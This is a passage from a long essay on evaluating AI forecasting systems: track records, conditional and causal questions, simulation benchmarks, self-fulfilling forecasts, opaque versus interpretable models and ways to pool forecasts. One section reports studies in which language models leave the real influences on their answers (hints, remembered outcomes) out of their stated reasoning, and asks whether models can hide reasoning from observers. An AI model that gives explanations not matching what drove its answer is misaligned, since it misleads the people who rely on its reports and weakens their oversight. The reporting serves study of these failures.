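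Public records are weighted toward short-term questions with plenty of data. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out in early 2026 that most of the benchmark's resolved questions were of this kind, while the longer-range ones that need more judgment were still pending. The company has a commercial interest in saying this, but anyone can check it against the list of questions.

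### Conditional and causal questions

Suppose a government is deciding whether to send warships to escort tankers through the strait. The conditional question is how likely the strait is to close if the government sends escorts, whatever its reasons. The causal question is how much the escorts themselves would change the chance of closure.

The two answers can point in opposite directions, because governments send escorts when they are already worried. The table gives an invented example.

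| Situation | How likely it is | Chance of escorts | Chance of closure with escorts | Chance of closure without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 30% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Calm | 70% | 10% | 4% | 5% |

Escorts cut the risk of closure by a fifth in both tense and calm times. But they mostly sail in tense times, so the strait closes in 32% of the cases with escorts and only 9% of the cases without. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but an official who took them as advice would not send escorts. The causal effect of escorts is the difference between always sending them, which gives a 14.8% chance of closure, and never sending them, which gives 18.5%.

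Alexander describes the same problem with elections and recessions, and suggests a possible solution. The forecaster makes a separate conditional forecast for each combination of background facts, as in the table's tense and calm cases. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. It would presumably go wrong if the forecaster left out an important fact, such as a secret warning that made the government send the ships.

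Conditional and causal forecasts are hard to include in a track record. A conditional forecast can be scored only if the condition comes true. With a causal forecast, if a navy sends escorts, nobody sees what would have happened without them. A randomised trial can measure the average effect of a drug, but navies don't assign missions at random. A system could therefore answer thousands of questions without being tested on the kind that policy makers most need answered.

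Skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, as if they didn't quite understand the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to a year later thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, but expected gradual improvement.

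### Replaying the same world a thousand times

The institute planned to score causal forecasts using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations found cities, trade and fight. A researcher can load a saved game, change one thing and play on, then compare what happens with and without the change. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (June 2026), Lee, Merrill and Karger reported pilots in which they turned one civilization into a republic or gave it 500 extra gold.

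In November, a second *ForecastBench-Sim* paper (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger version. Computer players played eight games to turn 60, and 24 language models read a report on the state of play. The researchers then continued each game 1,000 times with different random numbers. They used the share of continuations in which an event happened as its true probability, so they could compare a forecast of 60% with a true probability of 45% instead of with a single yes or no. This removes most of the luck that makes real track records take so long to become informative.

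To test conditional forecasts, the researchers told the models one true fact about what happened after turn 60 and asked the question again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction about nine times in ten. But they moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. None of the models beat a baseline that ignored the fact and used the frequency of similar events in other games.

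The causal test used a disease simulator in which 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. That is encouraging, but the effect of a vaccine is about as well documented as any causal effect.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, got worse results from a modified Freeciv. They edited saved games and also made placebo edits that should have had little or no effect. Eleven models changed their forecasts as much for the placebos as for the real edits. Nine of them would have done clearly better on the main set of games by predicting that the real edits changed nothing. Models that were good at ordinary forecasts weren't consistently good at forecasting the effects of edits. In one of the June pilots, a Claude model hardly changed its forecast in response to a placebo, so the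 problem may depend on the model or the wording.

These experiments tested models without the scaffolds that the best AI forecasters use, and the November experiment used the models' lowest reasoning settings. The opponents in Freeciv also follow fixed rules, unlike a navy. Alexander argues for using the game anyway because, even if the real world is harder to forecast, the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in both, though nobody knows yet whether it is.

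The government can still check the forecasts against each other. If a system says there is a 31% chance of escorts, a 32% chance of closure with them and a 9% chance without, the overall chance of closure has to be

0.31 × 32% + 0.69 × 9% ≈ 16%.

If the system gives 25% when asked directly but its other forecasts imply a different probability, at least one of its forecasts is wrong, and a gambler betting at its odds could guarantee a profit. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the largest such profit to measure how inconsistent models were in forecasting stock returns. The models were less consistent when the events had more logical connections, and irrelevant details could make the inconsistency ten times worse. This check needs no outcomes, so it is useful where there is no record, but it can't show that a forecast is right, because forecasts can be consistent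 with each other and still be wrong.

### Forecasts for 2040

Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post on AI superforecasters describes asking FutureSearch's system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2040. Their agreement is perhaps reassuring about the arithmetic, but all three may have started from the same evidence, fifty years of failed cold vaccines.

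There is very little evidence about human accuracy over such periods, because few people wrote down precise long-range forecasts decades ago. Tetlock collected some, and in 2023 he and his colleagues published a study of forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, where expertise had given no advantage at short range. The researchers picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, so the results are probably a poor guide to anything that changes quickly.

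For language models, the evidence comes mostly from simulations. In the June Freeciv test, the models' errors on numerical questions were nearly five times as large at 210 turns ahead as at 30. Some of that increase is unavoidable because the distant future is harder to predict. A good forecaster would give wider ranges to allow for this, but the models' ranges weren't wide enough. In the November paper, Lee and colleagues also asked 28 models about past measles seasons in American states. They asked for, among other things, a number of cases that the outcome should exceed only a quarter of the time. In forecasts made twenty weeks ahead, the outcome exceeded that number 82% of the time. If a model is this overconfident about the next five months, there is little reason to trust its ranges for 2040.

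Waiting longer won't fix the problem for AI systems. The first of ForecastBench's ten-year questions will resolve in 2034, and by then the systems that answered them will be long out of use. A customer would have to assume that the newer systems had the same long-range skill. The diplomat has a small advantage because he will still be the same forecaster in ten years.

### Forecasting AI itself

A good record is also weak evidence of future accuracy when the world is changing in new ways, and AI progress is the clearest recent case. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject specialists forecast long-term dangers and some nearer events. The table shows the probabilities they gave to advances that AI had made by mid-2025.

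| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Result reached on a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result reached on a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Result reached on a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters had better records than almost anyone, but those records were on geopolitics, and here they did worse than the specialists on all four questions.

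Forecasters were surprised again in 2026. Alexander reports that in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. These problems are famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar reward. OpenAI released a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of code for a proof-checking program and says independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day.

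The 5% forecast alone isn't strong evidence against the people who made it. Events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty, and people will write about the ones that do. Low forecasts on this subject have also been right. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, 73 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that this would happen before July 2025, and it didn't.

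Whether a forecast counts as a miss can also depend on the question's wording. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives a 2% chance that AI will have solved or substantially helped to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, and 40% by 2030. The 2% may turn out to be a good forecast, even though it looks foolish now. Under the question's wording, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, says so. Mayland had read the institute's rules, which require at least two years to pass after publication. A proof from 2026 therefore can't count before late 2028.

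A run of misses in the same direction is harder to explain away. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, collects many of them:

- More than 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of the Millennium kind.
- Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. It reached 94% by September.
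- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026. They passed $100 billion in July.

An unbiased median forecast should be too slow only half the time, so a long run of forecasts that were too slow would be strong evidence of bias if the questions were unrelated. It is weaker evidence for AI forecasts, because one unexpectedly good year for AI makes them all look too slow at once.

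The stronger evidence is that forecasters expected slower AI progress than occurred in 2022, in late 2024, in 2025 and again in the summer of 2026, even though the later ones could learn from the earlier misses. If the four errors were independent and equally likely to fall in either direction, the chance that all four forecasts would be too slow is one in 16. That suggests a real bias, though the evidence isn't overwhelming, and Todd went looking for underestimates. He does include forecasts that held up, such as the common expectation that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. An older set of forecasts also held up. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a survey of 352 AI scientists six years later and judged that, overall, their forecasts of 32 milestones had been "just right".

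A company that depends on AI progress could respond by adjusting every forecast towards faster progress, but it would have to notice when the forecasters had started doing the same. Todd says he had corrected his own mistakes by the end of 2025, so correcting his later forecasts again might overshoot.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast that a bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the rain. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the event more likely and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely.

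In a simple model, the forecaster publishes a probability *p*, people react, and the true chance becomes

*q* = *a* + *bp*.

Here *a* is the chance of the event if the forecaster publishes 0%, and *b* measures how strongly people react. The forecast is self-fulfilling if *b* is positive and self-defeating if it is negative.

Suppose published warnings about the strait prompt governments to negotiate, so that the true chance of closure is *q* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, where *p* is the published forecast. A forecaster who publishes 60% brings the true chance down to 30%. After many such crises, events given 60% will have happened only 30% of the time, and the forecaster will look alarmist. The only calibrated forecast in this model is 40%, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. But the strait then closes 40% of the time instead of 30%, so a government that hired the better-calibrated forecaster would get more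 closures.

Suppose the bank's probability of failure is *q* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*, where *p* is the published forecast. The calibrated forecast is 50%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who publishes 100% raises the probability of failure to 90% and expects a much better score of 0.10. Publishing 0% gives the same expected score, because the bank then has a 90% chance of surviving. The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event, since an influential forecaster can improve the score by making the outcome more certain.

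The philosopher Carissa Véliz worries about this kind of power. Harford quotes her as saying that the only way to be sure where people will be tomorrow is "to make them be there", and adds that the world's most powerful companies control the AI systems now learning to forecast. A company that predicts what its customers will buy, and also decides which products they see, could have a superb record without much foresight. Nobody could tell from the forecasts and outcomes alone whether the company had foreseen the purchases or influenced them. Smaller players can also have a motive to interfere. The Astral Codex Ten post mentions rare cases of people threatening journalists to suppress information that would lose them money on a prediction market.

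For now, most AI forecasts probably have little effect on the events they predict. But if banks, ministries and shipping companies all consult the same few systems, the forecasts will start to change those events, and a record from the years when hardly anyone used the systems won't show how well they perform under the new conditions.

### The treaty that Alexander didn't want to give up on

In the same post, Alexander asked the two AI systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres were doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. These forecasts were unwelcome because the movement Alexander belongs to had recently put a lot of money and effort into getting such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at, but admitted that it was "a bad look"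 to reject them the first time they seriously challenged his worldview.

The excuse has some merit. No treaty like this has ever existed, so no forecaster has a record on similar ones. Alexander also notes that AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI, and a forecaster who underestimates AI progress may underestimate how frightened governments will become. Suppose the system puts a 10% chance on governments becoming seriously frightened, and a 10% chance on a treaty if they do and 0.2% if they don't. The overall chance of a treaty is then about 1.2%. If the real chance of serious fright is 50%, the chance of a treaty rises to 5.1%. The known bias could therefore make the forecast several times too low, which is a good reason to doubt the 1% but not a reason to believe 30%.

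The rest of the case is weaker because a treaty is a political event, and the people with good records on AI have mostly earned them on technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews two well-known AI scenarios and finds that the technical predictions largely held up, while many of the political and cultural ones failed. For example, one of the scenarios, *AI 2027*, predicted that China would have centralised its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete with each other. Several of the failed predictions were of upheavals that never happened, whereas Alexander's argument requires the AI systems to be underestimating the chance of upheaval.

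There is also little sign that language models underestimate the chance of rare events. Lee and colleagues asked models to forecast events in a simulated city. The events had an average true probability of 1.5%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. This is no reason to think that a forecast of 1% is too low, and only a weak reason to think it is too high, because the researchers picked the events for being rare, which makes almost any imperfect forecaster look too high.

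The timing of this objection is also suspicious. Alexander checked the forecast about colds against other forecasters but never dismissed it as outside the record, although it extends fourteen years ahead and depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. A fair test is whether he would have dismissed the treaty forecast if it had been 60%. Anyone using this objection honestly should write down which kinds of question the record doesn't cover before asking for the forecast.

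A sound objection removes the support that the record gave to the 1% forecast, but it doesn't support the objector's own estimate, which usually has no record on such treaties either. That leaves a rough guess, with a wide margin of error, based on how often rival powers have signed comparable agreements.

Alexander's movement can decide what to do without settling the number. The post gives no deadline for the treaty, so nobody could score either forecast, and both presumably assume some campaigning. A donor needs to answer a causal question, which is how much another $10 million would raise the chance of the treaty. The money might be very well spent if it raised the chance from 1% to 2%, but it would be wasted if the chance were 40% with or without it.

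## What does seeing the method add to the record?

When a record doesn't cover the question at hand, it makes sense to examine the method. Olszewski and Sandroni's work suggests that this can help even when two records are identical. But people rely on many things they don't understand simply because they work, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about when that is good enough.

### Relying on what works

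Medicine offers the clearest case for relying on results alone. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies patients' moods. Some treatments with a convincing explanation did harm. Surgeons treating breast cancer used to remove far more tissue, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

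Defenders of opaque medical software conclude that testing matters more than explanation wherever knowledge of causes is incomplete. A hospital that rejects the more accurate of two systems because nobody can explain it will misdiagnose more patients. But they say a regulator should approve a system only for the task on which someone has tested it, as it approves a drug for particular diseases. The tests should compare the system with current practice on new patients, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards. Epic's sepsis model, which many hospitals were using before outsiders tested it, would not have met these conditions.

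Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, make a similar case for computer simulations, which have too many steps for a person to check. They start from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but a reliable machine will probably make the next cup good too, and the drinker doesn't need to know how it works.

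The drinker does need some reason to think that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons for a simulation:

- **Verification and validation.** Programmers check that the code solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and scientists compare the results with measurements.
- **Robustness.** Researchers see whether differently built models agree. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, though one gave a total 5 to 10% larger.
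- **History.** The techniques behind the simulation have their own record of successes and failures.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the assumptions and say what range of results is believable. This is weak evidence by itself.

Each source must also be reliable, since a long list of past successes can't be trusted if whoever scored them made mistakes. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

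So even this defence of opaque computation requires more than a track record, because somebody has to open the code to verify it, as Florida's hurricane reviewers do. The account also suits a language model less well than a simulation, because the model's billions of numbers are not supposed to solve any equations. That removes much of the first source, which Durán and Formanek consider the strongest.

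### The case for looking inside

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people often accept opacity without getting better predictions in return. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or income, simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 facts about each person. She compares it with a model with only three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. The two models made errors at similar rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

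The simple model is also much easier to challenge. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). After a New York parole board turned him down, Glenn Rodríguez found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form, but he couldn't show how much it had changed his score because the weights were secret. European law lets people contest some fully automated decisions, but Rudin points out that it isn't clear whether the explanation they receive has to match what the model does.

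A good record doesn't resolve this complaint. Even if a program is right about 95% of prisoners, the other 5% still have a reason to ask what went wrong. The shipping manager's case is different because the forecast is about a strait, not a person who could appeal against it.

Inspection can also reveal a false assumption before it does any harm. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a neural network that learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as safer than average, which was correct only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the network to decide who could go home, it would have sent away some of the people most in danger. Nobody could have found this problem in the network's record, because the asthma patients in it had received the extra care.

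Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the effect of asthma. Defenders of opaque systems reply, correctly, that the network's predictions were right for the question it was built to answer, and that the mistake would have been to use them for a different one. But somebody had to notice that the questions differed. An outsider could have noticed without seeing the code, by comparing the network's predictions for the same invented patient with and without asthma, but only if they had thought to test asthma.

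Rudin also rejects the argument that disclosure lets people game a model. If the only way to improve a credit score is to become a better borrower, a lender should be glad when people try. Such a model is a good aim for designers, but the mortgage pools that bankers built to fit the rating agencies' models suggest that it is hard to achieve.

Her stronger proposal is to ban opaque models from high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable one exists. Her weaker proposal is to make sellers report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that every customer has a baseline. Neither would help the manager much, because finding three good rules for predicting a strait's closure would require data on thousands of past closures, which nobody has.

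### Google Flu Trends

From 2008 to 2015, Google estimated the amount of flu in the United States from what people typed into its search engine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official figure, the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness, one to two weeks late, while Google's estimate took about a day. To build the model, Google compared 50 million common searches with the official figures for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best, but it never published the list.

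*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the estimates with ten seasons of health data. The table shows how closely the original model followed local and national figures, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ups and downs and 0 is no match.

| Area | Weeks used to build the model | Later weeks |
|---|---|---|
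| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 |

The worst failure came in spring 2009, when swine flu arrived. At the peak in New York City, 14.3% of emergency visits were for flu-like illness, while Google's estimate for the state was 1.4%. Google revised the model that September, but it later overestimated flu. Its estimate of the national peak in the 2012–13 season was 10.6%, while the official figure was 6.1%. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks up to September 2013.

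The choice of score hid some of this. During the first wave of swine flu, the original model's national estimates barely rose, but their correlation with the official figures was 0.91 because the two rose and fell at the same times. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), by a team from Google and the CDC, concluded that the model had done well. Olson and colleagues blame this conclusion on the use of correlation, which doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size.

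A simple baseline would have exposed the problem. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested the rule that this week's figure will equal last week's. From 2007 to 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google by 0.38. That comparison favors the rule because it uses official figures that the CDC revised later. With the figures available at the time, the rule was still more accurate, with an error of 0.27 points against Google's 0.42. Flu-like illness accounted for about 1.9% of visits on average in those weeks.

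Outsiders could discover all of this without the search terms, but they needed the terms to find out why it happened. Olson and colleagues write that secrecy made it hard to identify the causes or suggest improvements. News coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu. Google's search engine also began to suggest related searches in 2011 and possible diagnoses in 2012, and either change could have increased the searches that the model counted.

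Seeing the full list of search terms would have made the 2009 failure easier to foresee. Google had said it removed some searches, such as those about high school basketball, that matched the flu figures only because they had the same season. The list might have shown how many of the remaining terms also tracked winter rather than flu, and so would be no use in a spring epidemic. Some critics warned early on, from the published description alone, that the method might fit the past too closely.

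But Google's engineers could see every search term, and they still missed the pandemic and then overestimated later seasons. A more important weakness, unrelated to the search terms, was that Google had retrained the model only once a year and had not used the CDC's figures during the season, as it explained in 2014. The estimates could therefore stay wrong for months. Outside researchers showed that this could be fixed without seeing the method. When they combined Google's estimates with its recent errors and older official figures, the average error was 0.23 points, compared with 0.49 for Google alone and 0.31 for the official figures alone.

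Flu Trends is therefore better evidence for using baselines and correcting forecasts often than for making methods transparent. *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* warns against confusing simplicity with adaptability, and using last week's figure as the forecast did well largely because that figure is updated every week. Google closed the public site in 2015 and gave the data to researchers. It told MobiHealthNews that it had not lost confidence in the data's accuracy (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

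### Simple rules against experts

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula, on matters such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formula did as well or better in all but one. In 2000, Grove and colleagues analysed 136 such studies and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. The experts were clearly better in only a small minority of the studies.

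Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even a crude formula can predict better than expert judgment. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology students had a correlation of 0.19 with how the faculty judged them some years later. An equally weighted sum of college grades, an exam score and the quality of the college had a correlation of 0.48. With statistically fitted weights, the correlation was 0.38 on new students. These figures cover only students the committee had admitted, which probably makes its judgment look worse than it was, but the formula was tested on the same students.

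Simple rules can also beat complicated models. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a review by Green and Armstrong, two long-standing advocates of simple methods, who found 97 comparisons in which the complex models had 27% more error on average. Managers at one airline assumed that customers who hadn't bought anything for nine months would not buy again. This rule was wrong for 23% of customers, compared with 27% for a standard statistical model.

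If a published rule performs as well as an opaque forecaster, a customer should usually choose the rule, because it is cheap and anyone can see when it no longer applies. In Meehl's famous example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. An opaque model makes this kind of correction harder. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. A judge could therefore leave seriousness out, or count it twice, without realising.

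But if experts see a broken leg in every second case and override the formula each time, they will lose most of its advantage.

### How can a novice choose between experts?

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone who knows nothing about a subject can decide which of two experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and how many other experts agree with each.

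Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to use because she can't check the claims in them. She can notice if one expert answers every objection while the other ignores them, but a trained debater can also answer every objection. Experts' interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

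Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a novice can check a prediction that she could never have made. Only an astronomer can work out that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. But novices can rarely get the record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

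Agreement is the evidence most likely to mislead someone consulting several AI systems. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the strait will close. A system then warns her of a closure, and she knows that it warns before 80% of closures but also in 20% of cases where nothing happens. The warning is four times as likely if a closure is coming, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or a 50% chance. A warning from a second, equally good system raises the chance to 80% if its errors are independent of the first's, but leaves it at 50% if it copies the first.

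Goldman shows that even if the second expert is not a perfect copy of the first, their agreement adds nothing when the second is just as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when it is right. The manager therefore needs to know a little about both methods, such as whether they use the same language model, articles or market price. She can learn this without understanding how either method turns the evidence into a forecast.

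### Does a language model's explanation reveal its method?

A language model gives reasons with every forecast, but they may not be how it reached the forecast. Harford notes that language models, like human experts, are good at justifying themselves plausibly. Researchers have tested whether the stated reasons are the real ones by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it.

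In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When adding the hint switched a model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer, so a long explanation of a forecast is no sign that it includes what actually led to the forecast.

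In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without hints. They asked whether one thing was bigger or earlier than another, then asked the reverse in a separate conversation. Some models repeatedly answered yes to both, with a sensible-looking argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this on 13% of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it on only 0.04% when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model had done badly on the hints, so no single number measures how truthful a model's explanations are.

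How much a model's written steps reveal depends largely on whether the model needs them to reach its answer. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models have trouble hiding their reasoning on tasks too hard to do without writing it out. This is encouraging for long calculations. But a model can use a hint without mentioning it, and the same is probably true of a market price or a remembered outcome, the influences that matter most in forecasting. In the 2026 backtests, models rarely disclosed in their explanations that they were drawing on remembered outcomes.

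People aren't necessarily better at this. In a 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none gave its position as a reason. The diplomat is also harder to test than the language model, because he will remember the first question when the manager asks it again.

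She can test the model's explanation by removing the evidence for each reason, one at a time. If the explanation lists a naval build-up as the main reason for the 60% forecast, she can delete every mention of the build-up and rerun the model several times. A forecast that stays at 60% suggests the explanation was wrong, unless the remaining articles still imply a build-up. This takes an afternoon and works on any system that lets her control the evidence.

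### What a bought number doesn't teach

Harford adds a reason to care about the method apart from accuracy. People learn from making a forecast, just as they learn from drafting an essay, and they lose this if a machine produces the forecast for them. Scenario planning, in which experts and decision makers together describe several possible futures, is useful partly because it makes them think through things they would rather avoid.

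There is some evidence for this. Harford reports that Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found forecasting tournaments tend to make participants less politically polarised, presumably because good forecasting requires an open mind. That doesn't show that participants make better decisions at work. Still, if the manager's staff spend a morning working on the strait forecast themselves, they may discover that one of their customers could wait three weeks for its oil, which they couldn't have learned from a probability of closure.

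A team can get both benefits by writing down its own forecasts before looking at the machine's. If it sees the machine's forecast of 60% first, it will probably end up explaining why 60% is right.

### Where the two sides differ

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different examples in mind. Aspirin acts on the human body, which works much as it did a century ago, so an old record is still good evidence. Google's search engine changed within a few years, and so did the way people used it. Someone who relies on a record assumes that conditions stay stable for longer than it takes to notice a change.

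Users can soon discover that flu estimates are consistently too high, because an official figure arrives every week. If the estimates were as likely to be too low as too high, six high ones in a row would happen by chance only once in 64 tries. Errors in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar, so a careful user would wait for more than six, but would still know within a season. Even a quick discovery can come too late, however. During California's 2018 wildfires, Google displayed a secret model's report that the air was ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars.

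A false assumption in a model of the strait could go uncorrected for decades because closures are so rare. People who want to inspect the model have the better case here, although inspection might not find the mistake.

The remaining disagreement is about explanations that are only partly true. Rudin's three rules are the whole model, so they can't misdescribe it. Most explanations of complex models are simplified copies of them, and she argues that if a copy is wrong a tenth of the time, nobody can trust the copy or the original model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help doctors understand a system and make more accurate decisions with it.

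Which of them is right depends on which forecasts the copy gets wrong. Suppose the risk-analysis firm gives the manager a simplified description of its model that reproduces 980 of its last 1,000 forecasts. If the other 20 are scattered at random, the description is very useful. But if they are the 20 forecasts about blocked straits, which are the ones she needs, the description is wrong about all of them despite being 98% accurate overall.

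## How much should a decision maker rely on an opaque forecast?

The shipping manager has her own estimate, and she can let an opaque forecast move it a little or a lot instead of accepting the forecast completely or ignoring it. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes Morris's 1974 remark that a probability represents what the expert knows but "is information" to the decision maker. She can treat the forecast as one more piece of evidence and ask how much weight it deserves.

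### Combining 10% with 30%

Suppose a second strait may close this month. For $20,000 the manager can rent storage that would save the company $100,000 if it did. As with rerouting the tankers, renting pays on average if

chance of closure > cost of protection ÷ loss avoided = 20 ÷ 100 = 20%.

Her own estimate is 10%, so she wouldn't rent. An AI forecaster whose method she can't examine gives 30%, which would justify renting. A common way to combine the estimates is to average their log-odds.

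1. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. They are 0.1/0.9, or 0.111, for her estimate and 0.3/0.7, or 0.429, for the AI forecast.
2. The natural logarithms of these odds are −2.20 and −0.85.
3. With equal weights, the average is −1.52.
4. Reversing the first two steps turns −1.52 into odds of 0.218, which is a probability of about 18%.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that log-odds measure the strength of evidence. Averaging them gives the probability someone would reach after seeing evidence of average strength. The table shows the results for other weights.

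| Weight on the AI forecast | Combined chance of closure | Average gain from renting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | −$10,000 |
| 25% | 13.5% | −$6,500 |
| 50% | 17.9% | −$2,100 |
| 60% | 20% | $0 |
| 75% | 23.4% | $3,400 |
| 100% | 30% | $10,000 |

She should rent only if the right weight for the AI forecast is above about 60%. Whether it is above 60% is easier to judge than the exact weight, and if it is close to 60%, a wrong choice does little harm on average.

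The break-even weight depends heavily on how extreme the forecast is. An AI forecast of 22% would need 87% of the weight to justify renting, while one of 85% would need only 21%. An overconfident source can therefore determine her decision even if she gives it little weight. A forecast of 100% has infinite log-odds and would make the average 100% at any weight above zero, so she should cap such forecasts before averaging.

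### Same evidence or different evidence?

Averaging log-odds isn't always right. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out which rule suits which situation in *Every pooling rule has its world*. An ordinary average of the probabilities, which gives exactly 20% here, is correct when one of two interpretations applies and nobody knows which. For example, she and the AI forecaster may have understood "closed" differently, and the insurer could accept either meaning.

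If two forecasts rest on separate evidence, the combined chance can be higher than either. Suppose a human forecaster and an AI system both start from a 5% chance that a strait will close this month, because similar straits close in 5% of comparable months. A port agent's phone call then raises her estimate to 10%, and satellite images raise the AI forecast to 30%. The call multiplied the odds by 2.1 and the images multiplied them by 8.1. If the call and the images are independent evidence, multiplying the starting odds by both numbers gives a 47.5% chance of closure. If both forecasters had instead relied on the same newspaper, multiplying would count it twice, and averaging the forecasts would be safer.

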